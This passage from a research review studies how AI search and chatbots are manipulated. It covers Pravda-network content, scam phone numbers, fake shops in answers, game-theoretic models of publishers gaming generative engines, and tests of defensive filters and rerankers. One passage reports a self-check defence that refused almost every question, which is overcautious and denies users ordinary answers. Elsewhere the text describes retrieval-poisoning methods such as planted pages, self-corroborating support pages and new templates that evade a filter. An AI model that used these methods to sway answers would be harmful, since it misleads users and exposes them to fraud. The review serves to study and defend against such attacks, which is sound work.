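NewsGuard had asked chatbots whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. When Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question, no chatbot referred to a Pravda site. In a quick test described by UTS, ChatGPT and Copilot called that claim and another that NewsGuard had tested false, and linked to fact-checkers. The data-void explanation predicts this result for a story that fact-checkers have covered. However, NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to these claims months earlier, which may have led AI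 companies to correct their answers. Repeating a published audit's questions is therefore a poor way to learn what chatbots would have said before it came out.

### What would separate flooding from data voids

The two explanations overlap. A data void explains why a bad page has no competition, but not who wrote it or why. Golebiewski and boyd's original account of data voids included manipulators who fill them on purpose. If a chatbot cites a Pravda page about an obscure rumour, the network may have set out to influence AI and succeeded only because nobody else had written about the rumour. The disagreement is over whether publishing millions of articles achieves more than publishing a few in the right places.

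To test this, researchers would need to vary the number of Pravda pages separately from the amount of reliable coverage. Suppose they collected 400 false claims, half appearing on five Pravda pages each and half on 100. Suppose also that fact-checkers had covered half the claims in each group. If AI search cited the network for 30% of the claims without a fact-check and 3% of those with one, regardless of the number of pages, missing coverage would explain the citations. If having 100 pages raised the rate to 20% even for claims with a fact-check, flooding would have its own effect.

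Real claims would be harder to compare, since the network may make the most copies of stories that are already popular elsewhere. It would help to track the same claims before and after the first fact-check, or to add and remove copies in a simulated search. Flooding could also create something like a data void on a well-covered subject if the copies push the primary evidence out of the top results, as they did in Yang and colleagues' test.

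Grooming in the strict sense works through training, so testing for it requires turning off the chatbot's search. DFRLab found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data, and reported further signs that models had absorbed it. Developers could have trained on the content in the archive, but they usually filter the archive first, and a few pages among billions may have little effect. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a small model, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and asking both about the network's claims. Outsiders could test commercial models by checking whether they repeat, without searching, details that appeared only on Pravda sites.

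The audits counted what chatbots wrote in reply to researchers. They don't show how many ordinary users saw or believed the claims, so they don't measure harm.

### False customer-support numbers

In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a campaign they named Dark Sourcery. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which draws on a report in Israel Defense, scammers post large numbers of messages, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages containing false phone numbers, email addresses and links. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes present these as a company's real contact details, so an answer can give a user a scammer's phone number.

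A traveller who wants to change a flight might therefore get the number of a fake call centre. The operator offers to make the change, then asks for card details or charges much more than the real price. The researchers stress that the scammers change only the material the models find and have not hacked the models themselves.

The researchers' system detected such attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. The count doesn't show how many of these brands had a false phone number given out by an AI product, or how many people called one. The evidence of intent is stronger than in many cases because the researchers describe the material as optimised for AI as well as for search engines, but the same posts could serve both purposes.

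Google told the researchers that this kind of misinformation falls outside its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the results consistently. Repeated audits of citations have shown that inconsistent results are normal for AI search, but such results can still hurt many people. If a false number appeared in 5% of answers, someone who asked the question ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing it. Among 100,000 customers who each asked once, about 5,000 would see it.

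Earlier reports do identify victims. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that people lost money after calling fraudulent support numbers in AI Overviews, although the entry's summary is AI-generated. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer who asked Google's AI for a cruise line's number because he needed a shuttle. The person who answered knew the pickup location and quoted accurate prices, so the developer gave his card details. He found fraudulent charges the next morning.

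His loss doesn't show that anyone planted the number to target AI. Gizmodo notes that con artists have been putting fake support numbers into Google Search for years. AI Overviews draw on Google's index, so an old scam could reach them unchanged. Aurascape, an AI security company, reported that scammers had got their numbers into both Perplexity's answers and AI Overviews, partly by posting them on hacked websites. A hacked site would give scammers some of the advantages of the older domain in Guerra and colleagues' data-void experiment, such as age and links from other sites.

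### Fake shops and login pages

Podqi, which sells brands protection against counterfeits, tested how often chatbots lead shoppers to unsafe sites. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the questions covered where to buy a brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

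Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi's count of risky sites included not only fake shops but also suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains, which do no harm until a scammer takes them over. Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without a warning, and 9% advised the user to avoid it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

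Across all 6,795 answers, about 9% contained a risky site, so about 5% recommended one (0.09 × 0.57). The rate was 16% for questions about regional shops and international delivery. Sometimes the chatbots invented a regional site for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, perhaps because searches can find more genuine pages for large brands.

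Podqi ran its questions in two rounds, and the share of answers that included a risky site fell from 12% in the first to 7% in the second. AI companies may have improved their products between rounds, or some of the sites may have disappeared from search results. Because the share changed so much within one month, neither figure is reliable as a long-term error rate. Google and OpenAI said they were still working on accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

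Most of Podqi's results don't show whether anyone targeted AI. Nobody planted the abandoned domains to mislead a chatbot, and the model itself made up the nonexistent regional sites. Antipov notes that the test used prepared questions and doesn't show how many real shoppers followed the links or lost money. Podqi sells brand protection, so it benefits from a broad definition of risk, but the separate figures for recommendations and warnings let readers apply a narrower one.

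According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to cloned sites of the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. It did not report how often such links appeared. The clones advertised discounts of up to 80%, took orders without delivering anything and stole payment details. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that OpenAI later removed the sites flagged by Ask Silver from its search index.

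Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the model with cloned pages. She also gave a simpler explanation for the Russell & Bromley case. The company went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so the brand no longer had an official website, although customers were still searching for it. A clone could fill that data void without any technique aimed at AI. This doesn't explain the Dunelm case, because Dunelm still has its own site, and it remains unclear how the Dunelm clone got into ChatGPT's results.

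Ask Silver also has an interest in the subject, since warnings about scams bring it publicity. Its listing on hunted.space describes a free service that checks links, phone numbers and screenshots for signs of fraud and has partnerships with UK financial institutions. National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, recommends the service in its own warning about scam sites in AI answers. Even so, OpenAI removed the sites, which supports Ask Silver's basic finding.

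Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports a much lower rate than Podqi's, using a stricter definition of danger. In June, the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and counted only links to live sites that attackers controlled. These links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49, and made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Asking about large brands may also have lowered the rate, since Podqi found fewer problems for them too.

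In Netcraft's 2025 research, 34% of the sites in chatbots' answers did not belong to the brand in question, and the main danger was that models made up addresses that an attacker could later register. The new links instead led to sites that attackers already ran. Netcraft interprets this as a sign that scammers are exploiting GEO. It also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, while techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. That gives scammers a reason to adapt. But a fake login page can also reach an answer simply because it resembles the real one, and Netcraft's counts don't separate such cases from deliberate manipulation of AI answers. The company, which sells monitoring and takedown services, advises brands to monitor AI answers and have impersonators' sites taken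 down.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's article about hot-dog-eating journalists imitated a common marketing tactic, the "best of" list that ranks its own publisher first. ProPublica mentions his test while arguing that the sources behind AI Overviews are easy to game. But Germain had no competitors, while a software company that ranked its own product first would have to compete with independent reviews and rivals' lists.

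AI search could still favour such a list. The audit by Chen, Wang and colleagues found that AI search favoured independent reviews for comparison questions, and a company's list has the same format as an independent review. A model that receives only an extract may not see who published it. The audit didn't test whether models confuse company lists with independent reviews.

Intent is particularly hard to judge here, because companies also write these lists for human readers and ordinary search. A citation alone would not show that a list influenced an answer, since the product may deserve its place in the answer for other reasons. Comparing answers with and without the list in the search results would be more convincing. Any harm would also be harder to notice than a fraudulent card payment, because a customer who buys the second-best accounting software may never learn that there was a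 better option.

### Why case reports cannot give a success rate

The success rate of a type of campaign is the share of attempts that changed an answer, but case reports rarely include the number of attempts or the number that succeeded. Suppose scammers set up 1,000 fake shops for one brand, and two of them appear in 15% of AI answers about it. An audit of the answers would show 15%, although only 0.2% of the shops had succeeded. If the scammers had set up only those two shops, the audit result would be the same, but the success rate would be 100%.

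Collecting more cases wouldn't solve this, because investigators don't see a random sample. They have little to report when a campaign never reaches an answer, which makes campaigns look more successful than they are. They may also miss skilful campaigns altogether, which has the opposite effect. The $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem because the researchers knew about the attempt before they knew the result, but it was a single attempt.

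Estimating a campaign's effect requires comparing chatbot answers with answers to the same questions when the planted pages are absent. Even a complete list of campaigns would not show what each one caused, because a chatbot might, even without the Pravda network, have repeated a Russian claim from another outlet, or invented a regional shop without a scammer's help.

Harm has to be counted separately. Landymore and Antipov report how often risky shops appeared, but the number of customers who paid them is unknown. Some victims of the false phone numbers are known, but not how many people saw a number and ignored it. AI companies could fill part of this gap by using their logs to count how often answers displayed a particular address or phone number, and banks could add reports of fraud. Failed attempts would mostly appear only in the records of the people who made them.

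## Theory: what happens when publishers respond to the model

Case reports show what some publishers did, but not how publishers in general will react once AI search favours a particular kind of page. Researchers use game theory to try to predict this, assuming that each publisher does whatever benefits it most, given the rules and its rivals' choices.

In the simplest version, the model can't see whether a page is reliable. It sees features such as statistics, an author's name or the age of the domain, and it scores the page on those. Publishers see which pages win citations and can change their own features at some cost. A change pays if

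value of a citation × increase in the chance of getting one > cost of the change.

If a citation is worth $10 to a publisher and a table of figures raises the chance of one from 10% to 40%, the publisher profits from adding the table as long as it costs less than $3. Whether the figures are true matters to the publisher only if it changes the cost of the table or the chance of a citation.

### Strategic classification

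*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Contestant sees the rule and may alter an input, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, while Contestant wants it accepted. The paper's example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If schools used it for admissions, parents could raise the number by buying books that no one reads.

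Jury's best response is to allow for the gaming in advance. Suppose that pages are reliable if they start with at least five references and unreliable otherwise, that adding a reference costs 2, and that a citation is worth 10. If the engine requires five references, publishers will add the missing ones to any page that starts with one to four, because adding four costs only 8. If it requires nine, publishers will still add four to a page that starts with five, but a page that starts with four would need five more, which would cost 10 and leave the publisher nothing to gain. The engine again accepts only the reliable pages, although publishers have had to add references to some of them that readers didn't need. If a reference costs only 0.1, the same reasoning leads to a requirement of 104.

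This works only if the engine is given the cost of each change. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, which roughly means that each state of an input has its own cost and the cost of a change is the difference between the two states' costs. They proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

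Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard each feature is to change were only roughly right. Some features of spam are hard to change because the spammer needs them, such as the link in a message meant to spread malware.

### What a signal has to cost

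In the reference example, every publisher needed the same money or effort to add a reference. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies what happens when these amounts differ. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. Even if education teaches nothing useful, it can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones, provided that the less productive ones have to spend more money or effort to get it.

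Suppose a citation is worth 10 to every publisher, the engine cites any page with a certain signal, and the signal costs an honest publisher 4.

| Cost to a dishonest publisher | Honest publisher's profit | Dishonest publisher's profit | Who uses the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | −2 | Honest publishers only |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | Both |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | Both |

The signal separates the two kinds of publisher only if it costs the dishonest ones more than 10. The second row shows that a signal can cost dishonest publishers more than honest ones and still fail to separate them. Once both kinds use the signal, the engine can't use it to tell them apart, and honest publishers pay 4 only to match the dishonest ones.

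A signal that deters dishonest publishers on one subject can fail on another. One that costs 12 to fake would not deter them from insurance questions if a citation there were worth 50. Reuse lowers the cost, since a website that costs 12 to set up and carries five misleading pages costs only 2.4 per page. Penalties raise the expected cost, so a made-up statistic that costs 1 to write and carries a 50% chance of a penalty of 20 has an expected cost of 11.

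Dishonest publishers also differ in what it costs them to fake a signal. If 30% of them can fake it for less than 10, it will appear on every honest page and on 30% of the dishonest ones. Seeing it should then multiply the odds that a page is honest by about 3.3, so a signal is still useful evidence even if some dishonest publishers can fake it.

### Five signals and their costs

Statistics are easier for dishonest publishers to supply than for honest ones, which is the reverse of what a credibility signal needs. An honest publisher must run a survey or find a figure it can support, while a dishonest one can make up a number, as Aggarwal and colleagues' rewriting model did. Quotations are similar, although a living person may object to an invented one. Faking either carries a serious risk only if someone tries to trace the source and the publisher suffers when it doesn't exist.

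A publisher can also easily invent a doctor's name. A real doctor who signs false articles risks their career, but the engine can take that risk into account only if it can confirm that the doctor wrote the page.

Nobody can make a new domain six years old, but people can buy or hack old domains, and a seller charges honest and dishonest buyers the same price. In Guerra and colleagues' data-void experiment, planted pages did best on an old domain. Domain age is more useful as a measure of what the owner has to lose. A newspaper that has published on one site for 20 years would suffer badly if a search engine removed that site, whereas someone who bought a domain last week would lose little more than the purchase price.

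Independent corroboration comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. Other people often confirm a true claim for their own reasons, at no cost to its publisher, while the publisher of a false claim has to fake or pay for each confirmation. The honest publisher loses this advantage if the model counts pages instead of separate origins, as repetition bias leads it to do. The publisher of a false claim can then buy more posts, and the vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged only about $1 for each.

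Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, tested what happens when a publisher corroborates its own claims. In their simulation, an attacker added false claims to a page and then wrote a second, "support" page to justify them. When the checking model relied on the support page, it missed a substantial share of the false claims.

Penalising suspicious features can also demote good pages, which may have the same features. In a simplified model, Xu, Guo and Xiong proved that the platform's best penalty shrinks as manipulation becomes more closely correlated with quality, and is zero above a certain correlation. For example, if the most informative pages also contain the most statistics, an engine that marks down statistics will lose much of its best evidence.

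### When rivals might hold back

Publishers also respond to each other. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two sellers of interchangeable products who decide in every period whether to try to manipulate the ranking. They share a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the answers get worse and users lose trust.

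As an example, take p = 0.9, c = 0.02 and β = 0.2. The cost is what a $50 attack would amount to in a market that yields $2,500 per period. One seller's profits are then as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Seller attacks | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Attacking pays better whatever the rival does, yet both sellers end up with 0.16 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition offers a way out, since each seller can threaten to attack forever once the other has attacked. Restraint then pays if

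δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²),

where δ is how much a seller values profit in the next period relative to the same profit now. In the example the threshold is 0.56, so sellers who value next period's profit at 60% of today's would hold back.

Raising the cost of an attack always makes restraint easier, but making attacks less likely to succeed may not. If a defence cuts the success rate p from 0.9 to 0.4, the threshold in the example rises to 0.68, and the sellers who were holding back now attack. A lone attacker gains less, but retaliation also hurts much less, leaving each seller with 0.42 instead of 0.16. Attacks remain worthwhile for these sellers until the success rate falls below about 12%. Hu therefore recommends defences that also raise the cost of attacking and reduce what sellers earn when everyone attacks.

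Sellers need more patience to hold back from attacking if the punishment is mild. With tit-for-tat, where a seller retaliates once and then forgives, the patience threshold in the original example is 0.96. It is also 0.96 under permanent retaliation if mutual attacks don't shrink the market (β = 1). The β = 1 case may be closer to ordinary GEO, where gains approached zero in C-SEO Bench when every page used the same method, but nothing suggested that users would leave. If so, publishers have less reason to hold back from rewriting their pages than from planting hidden instructions.

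Hu assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Real publishers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and Hu acknowledges that this would make restraint harder to sustain. When sellers differ, restraint depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking. A few established brands might meet these conditions, but a scammer who plans to abandon a domain within a month has almost no reason to hold back.

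### Competing through effort

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, consider honest creators, who choose how much effort to put into a page. The search engine ranks pages by effort, and a creator earns

profit = effort × attention at the page's rank − cost of the effort.

Creators with equal costs vary their effort unpredictably, because a rival could narrowly beat any level it could foresee.

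AI Overviews reduce the attention users give to ordinary search results. Wu and colleagues had 50 people complete 24 search tasks on a simulated results page. The estimated probability that a user looked at the top result was 0.99 without an Overview and 0.76 with one that had no citations. If a creator's rank is fixed and their cost is the square of their effort, the most profitable effort is half the attention, so it would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. Adding four citations to the Overview restored a little under half of the total attention the pages had lost. Everyone saw the three layouts in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected these figures. In a field experiment with more than 1,000 users, reported by Agarwal and Sen in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8%.

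Wu and colleagues then simulated what happens once creators adjust. Overviews reduced the search engine's long-term profit in every setting, even when citations were spread evenly over the results. When the search engine chose citations to reward effort and also paid creators for it, profit rose in every setting, usually above its level without Overviews. If creators have equal costs, the best scheme can be as simple as paying the same amount per unit of effort at every rank except the last.

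All of this assumes that the engine can observe real effort. If it can observe only signs of effort, payments also make faking more attractive. In the earlier example, adding a payment of 3 to a citation worth 10 would make it profitable to fake a signal that costs 12 to fake.

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, argues that AI answers also reduce the information available for judging sources. These answers divert visits that fund content and show which sources people find useful.

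### Why secrecy helps only partly

Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy to protect an engine's scoring rule from gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. GEO companies already draw such inferences. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms such as Profound, Goodie and AirOps repeatedly question live AI search products, track which pages and brands appear, and use the results to decide what to write and where to post it.

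Random variation in the answers slows publishers who are trying to learn the engine's rule. A publisher would need about 400 answers for each version of a page to tell reliably whether a rewrite had raised its citation rate from 50% to 60%. That is a lot for the owner of one small site, but an agency can automate the queries and spread the cost over many clients. Keeping the rule secret may therefore put honest amateurs at a disadvantage to professional manipulators. Secrecy is most useful when the engine changes its rule faster than outsiders can learn it.

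A rule that rewards the right things needs less secrecy. Xu, Guo and Xiong designed one that penalises suspicious rewriting but gives credit for factual details that a checking model can find in the page's earlier version. When they told the simulated publisher the rule, the combined score for the platform and the publisher fell, but it stayed far above the score for a defence without this credit. That defence labelled suspicious pages, moved them down the list and warned the model about manipulation. However, the check would also give credit for a false claim if it appeared in the earlier version.

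### How the predictions compare with experiments

The best-supported prediction is that an advantage shrinks as competitors copy it. Nestaas and colleagues found the pattern behind Hu's payoffs when several attackers targeted the same model. Each attack helped the attacker when used alone, but everyone lost visibility when they all attacked. As Martinez points out, such experiments don't show where competition on the open web would settle. They also don't test whether the threat of retaliation deters anyone.

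Xu, Guo and Xiong's simulation supports the prediction that publishers adapt to a defence that only penalises. Over five rounds against such a defence, an automated rewriter added more and more unsupported claims to shopping pages, and the answers became worse than without rewriting. Both sides were language models, so the simulation shows that this can happen, but not that human publishers behave this way.

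The assumption that publishers choose the best response is also doubtful, since much of the usual advice backfired in E-GEO. A model may also keep relying on a signal after it becomes worthless. The models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested still favoured recent dates, which take almost no effort to fake, whereas GPT-5 marked down superlatives in E-GEO when told to watch for manipulation.

These results do not show that every signal must fail. Signals that are easy to fake lose their value once an engine rewards them, but a signal can survive even when everyone knows the rule if faking it takes more resources than a citation is worth. To sort real signals into these two groups, researchers would need to know how much a dishonest publisher must spend in money and effort to fake each one, and they have measured this for very few signals.

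## Tests of filters, source ratings and platform rules

An AI search company can act against manipulated pages without retraining the model that writes its answers. It can attach ratings to sources, filter out suspicious text before the model reads it, or penalise the publishers. Each of these defences can also hurt honest publishers, so one that blocks most manipulation may still be a bad choice.

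### Trust labels for conflicting sources

A trust label is a reliability rating attached to a source before the model reads it. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues tested where in the search process such labels help most. They built a dataset, CONFACT, from fact-checked claims for which Google's top ten results included both supporting and refuting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency carried the story, while the BBC reported that Pogba planned legal action over it.

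The researchers took the labels from MBFC and used them to remove sites with low credibility, adjust the ranking of passages, or give the model a description of each passage's source. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over true and false claims, for the 287 claims where human annotators confirmed that the pages conflicted. Accuracy would be misleading because 236 of the claims were false, so a model that always answered no would be right 82% of the time.

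| Use of the labels | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Removing sites with low credibility | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| Adjusting the ranking | 0.605 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| Describing each passage's source | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.698 |

Descriptions helped all three models slightly. The researchers mention a 10-point improvement for Llama 3.1 on the full set of 611 claims, but their results table shows a gain of only 2 to 3 points when comparing the model's direct answers with and without descriptions. Adjusting the ranking made results worse, probably because a credible site doesn't always have the most relevant passage. Ge and colleagues add that removing a doubtful page can also remove the context a model needs to recognise a misleading claim.

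Ordinary readers may not be able to supply the labels. Of the misleading sources that MBFC considered unreliable, the annotators rated about 70% as trustworthy.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, built credibility scores into the model's calculations. A language model has many attention heads, which control how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. CrAM finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers on a small sample of questions. In those heads, it multiplies the attention paid to each document by

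(document's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score).

The researchers gave small models four Wikipedia passages and one false document. On a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% correctly with only the Wikipedia passages and 36.8% with the false document added. GPT-3.5 scored the documents' credibility. Stating these scores in the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 36.8% to 49.5%, while removing low-scoring documents raised it to 57.7% and CrAM raised it to 62.2%. Stating the scores did not help every model, and it lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 28.0% to 20.5%.

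CrAM's formula gives the lowest-scoring document a weight of zero in the selected heads, even if its score is high. If three documents scored 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, the third document would get no weight in those heads. The experiment was unlikely to expose this problem because every set included a false document that deserved the lowest score.

### Ranking by relevance and reliability

When Ge and colleagues adjusted the ranking, they added credibility to relevance:

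ranking score = relevance + β × credibility,

where β sets how much credibility counts. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied instead:

ranking score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type.

The reliability values were chosen by hand and range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The following ranking uses these values with invented similarity scores for a question about taking a supplement with an antibiotic.

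| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, unknown to the system | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Pharmacist's blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Established newspaper | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Government health agency | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1 |

The new order is the reverse of the order by similarity. An unknown site can score at most 0.35, so the government page would beat even a perfect match from the laboratory if the government page's similarity was above 0.39. With the additive formula and a β of 0.2, the laboratory would stay first, at 1.02 against the agency's 0.88.

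In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, multiplying each document's ranking score by its reliability raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. It did much less against manipulation. The ten documents with false or misleading medical claims filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and on two questions the number of such documents in the top five rose from one to two. Ten questions are too few to rule out chance as the cause of these changes.

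The false documents in that comparison were also accurately labelled as AI-generated or user-generated text. The researchers found that false documents with better labels were harder to suppress. In the example above, a false page that passed as peer-reviewed research and matched the laboratory's similarity would score 0.90 and rank first.

### Filtering out false claims

A filter that examines the text itself doesn't depend on the publisher's label. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested several such filters on 247 questions, each with five web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two new versions of one page per question. The honest version improved only the presentation. The dishonest version also inserted a false claim in at least three places, with support such as invented experts and studies. An attack counted as a full success if the answer asserted the false claim and as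 half a success if it hedged.

The table averages results for three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 35B and Llama 4 Scout). Answer quality is the score out of 5 that a model gave to answers on questions with a dishonest page. The last two columns show the share of retrieved passages that each filter wrongly removed when the pages were untouched and when one had been honestly rewritten.

| Filter | Attack success | Answer quality | Removed, untouched pages | Removed, honest rewrite |
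|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 4.49 | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 4.37 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 4.38 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 4.48 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters built to catch content such as dangerous instructions, so they rarely flag a calm article with a false statistic. C-GEO Guard is a small detector that the researchers trained on dishonest rewrites from other questions. It cut attack success by 26.5 percentage points, a relative drop of 47.6%. It removed passages no more often when a page had been honestly optimized than when all the pages were untouched.

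The filter's false positive rate of 2.3% amounts to roughly one wrongly removed passage for every four questions, because the models received about 11 passages per question. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, presumably because other passages contained the same information. But a publisher whose passage the filter removed would still lose its chance of a citation.

Another defence, NeMo Self-Check, has the answering model check whether its draft follows from the retrieved passages. With Llama 4 Scout, it cut attack success to 0.4%, but only by refusing almost every question, including 98.4% of those with untouched pages. Even a working check of this kind would pass a false claim if a retrieved page supported it.

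Zheng and colleagues also argue that a poor filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict it. With Granite Guardian as the filter, Llama 4 Scout's answers got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. But the filter removed only about 17 passages across all 247 questions, too few to account for the 131 changed answers. Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation.

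C-GEO Guard worked less well on attacks that followed different instructions. When GPT-5.5 wrote dishonest pages from a new template that did not require repeating the claim three times, the filter cut attack success from 50.6% to 34.4%, a relative reduction of 32%. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the filter and tried to evade it.

### Demoting pages that contain no false claim

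*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack more broadly. Its rewritten pages change only how the original facts are presented. An attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a supporting source. Rewriting a page only to make it clearer could therefore count as an attack.

GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten with GEO methods, has two parts. A reranking model learns to place original pages above rewritten ones, and the answering model receives written advice on using sources, which another model has refined by comparing successful and failed defences. The researchers used 100 groups of queries, each with ten candidate pages. They built the defence on 12 groups and tested it on the other 88, rewriting one page per group with seven GEO methods.

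In the table below, "honest evidence" means the use of the other pages, relative to an answer written when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Attack success, average of five models | Honest evidence, average | Attack success, GPT-5.5 | Honest evidence, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
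| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The warning told models to scrutinise sources that might be manipulated. It reduced GPT-5.5's use of rewritten pages and of honest ones by the same proportion, about a fifth, so it seems to have lowered the model's reliance on sources in general. With Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, attack success fell by 4.5 points and use of honest evidence fell by less than one point.

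GEO Defender barely changed the average rating of answer quality. It also worked against the four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it, though less consistently against two of them. But a fair defence would return a rewritten page to its original position, and this one seems to push it lower. The system passes five of the ten pages to the model, so a page picked at random would get through half the time, but the rewritten pages ended up supporting only 6.2% of answers. If a clinic rewrote an accurate page to make it easier to follow, this defence might remove it almost entirely from AI search.

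### Mistaking AI writing for manipulation

Telling optimized pages from ordinary ones is harder when honest publishers also use AI to write. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with GEOFlagBench, a benchmark of 2,000 optimized pages and 1,200 ordinary ones. A third of the ordinary pages were written by people before October 2022, a third are the same pages with grammar and phrasing corrected by AI, and a third are AI-written articles with no optimization.

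Overall scores hid large differences in error rates between kinds of pages. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, had an F1 score of 0.876 at spotting optimized pages, but it wrongly flagged about 81% of ordinary AI-written pages, compared with about 4% of ordinary pages that originated with people. General-purpose models instead missed some kinds of optimized pages. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 98.7% of pages optimized with one automated method but only 3.7% of those that people had optimized by hand.

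Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of pages so that its score would rise when a page was optimized but stay about the same when AI had only polished the language. This raised the F1 score of their main model from 0.862 to 0.944. The gap in false-positive rates between AI-written and human-written originals shrank from 26 percentage points to 11, which would still put honest publishers who write with AI at a disadvantage.

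The researchers ran this detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for users' queries. It flagged 8.9% of them, including 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 from Wikipedia. Nobody knows which of these pages were optimized. In a separate test, the detector had detected 89% of optimized pages and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary ones, but all the ordinary pages dated from before October 2022. If it wrongly flags 5% of today's ordinary pages, the true share of optimized pages would be about 4.6%, and more than half of the flagged pages would not be optimized.

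The flagged share also rose with modification date, from 7.0% of pages modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those modified in 2026. Either more GEO or more AI writing would explain the rise. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date.

### Google's spam policy

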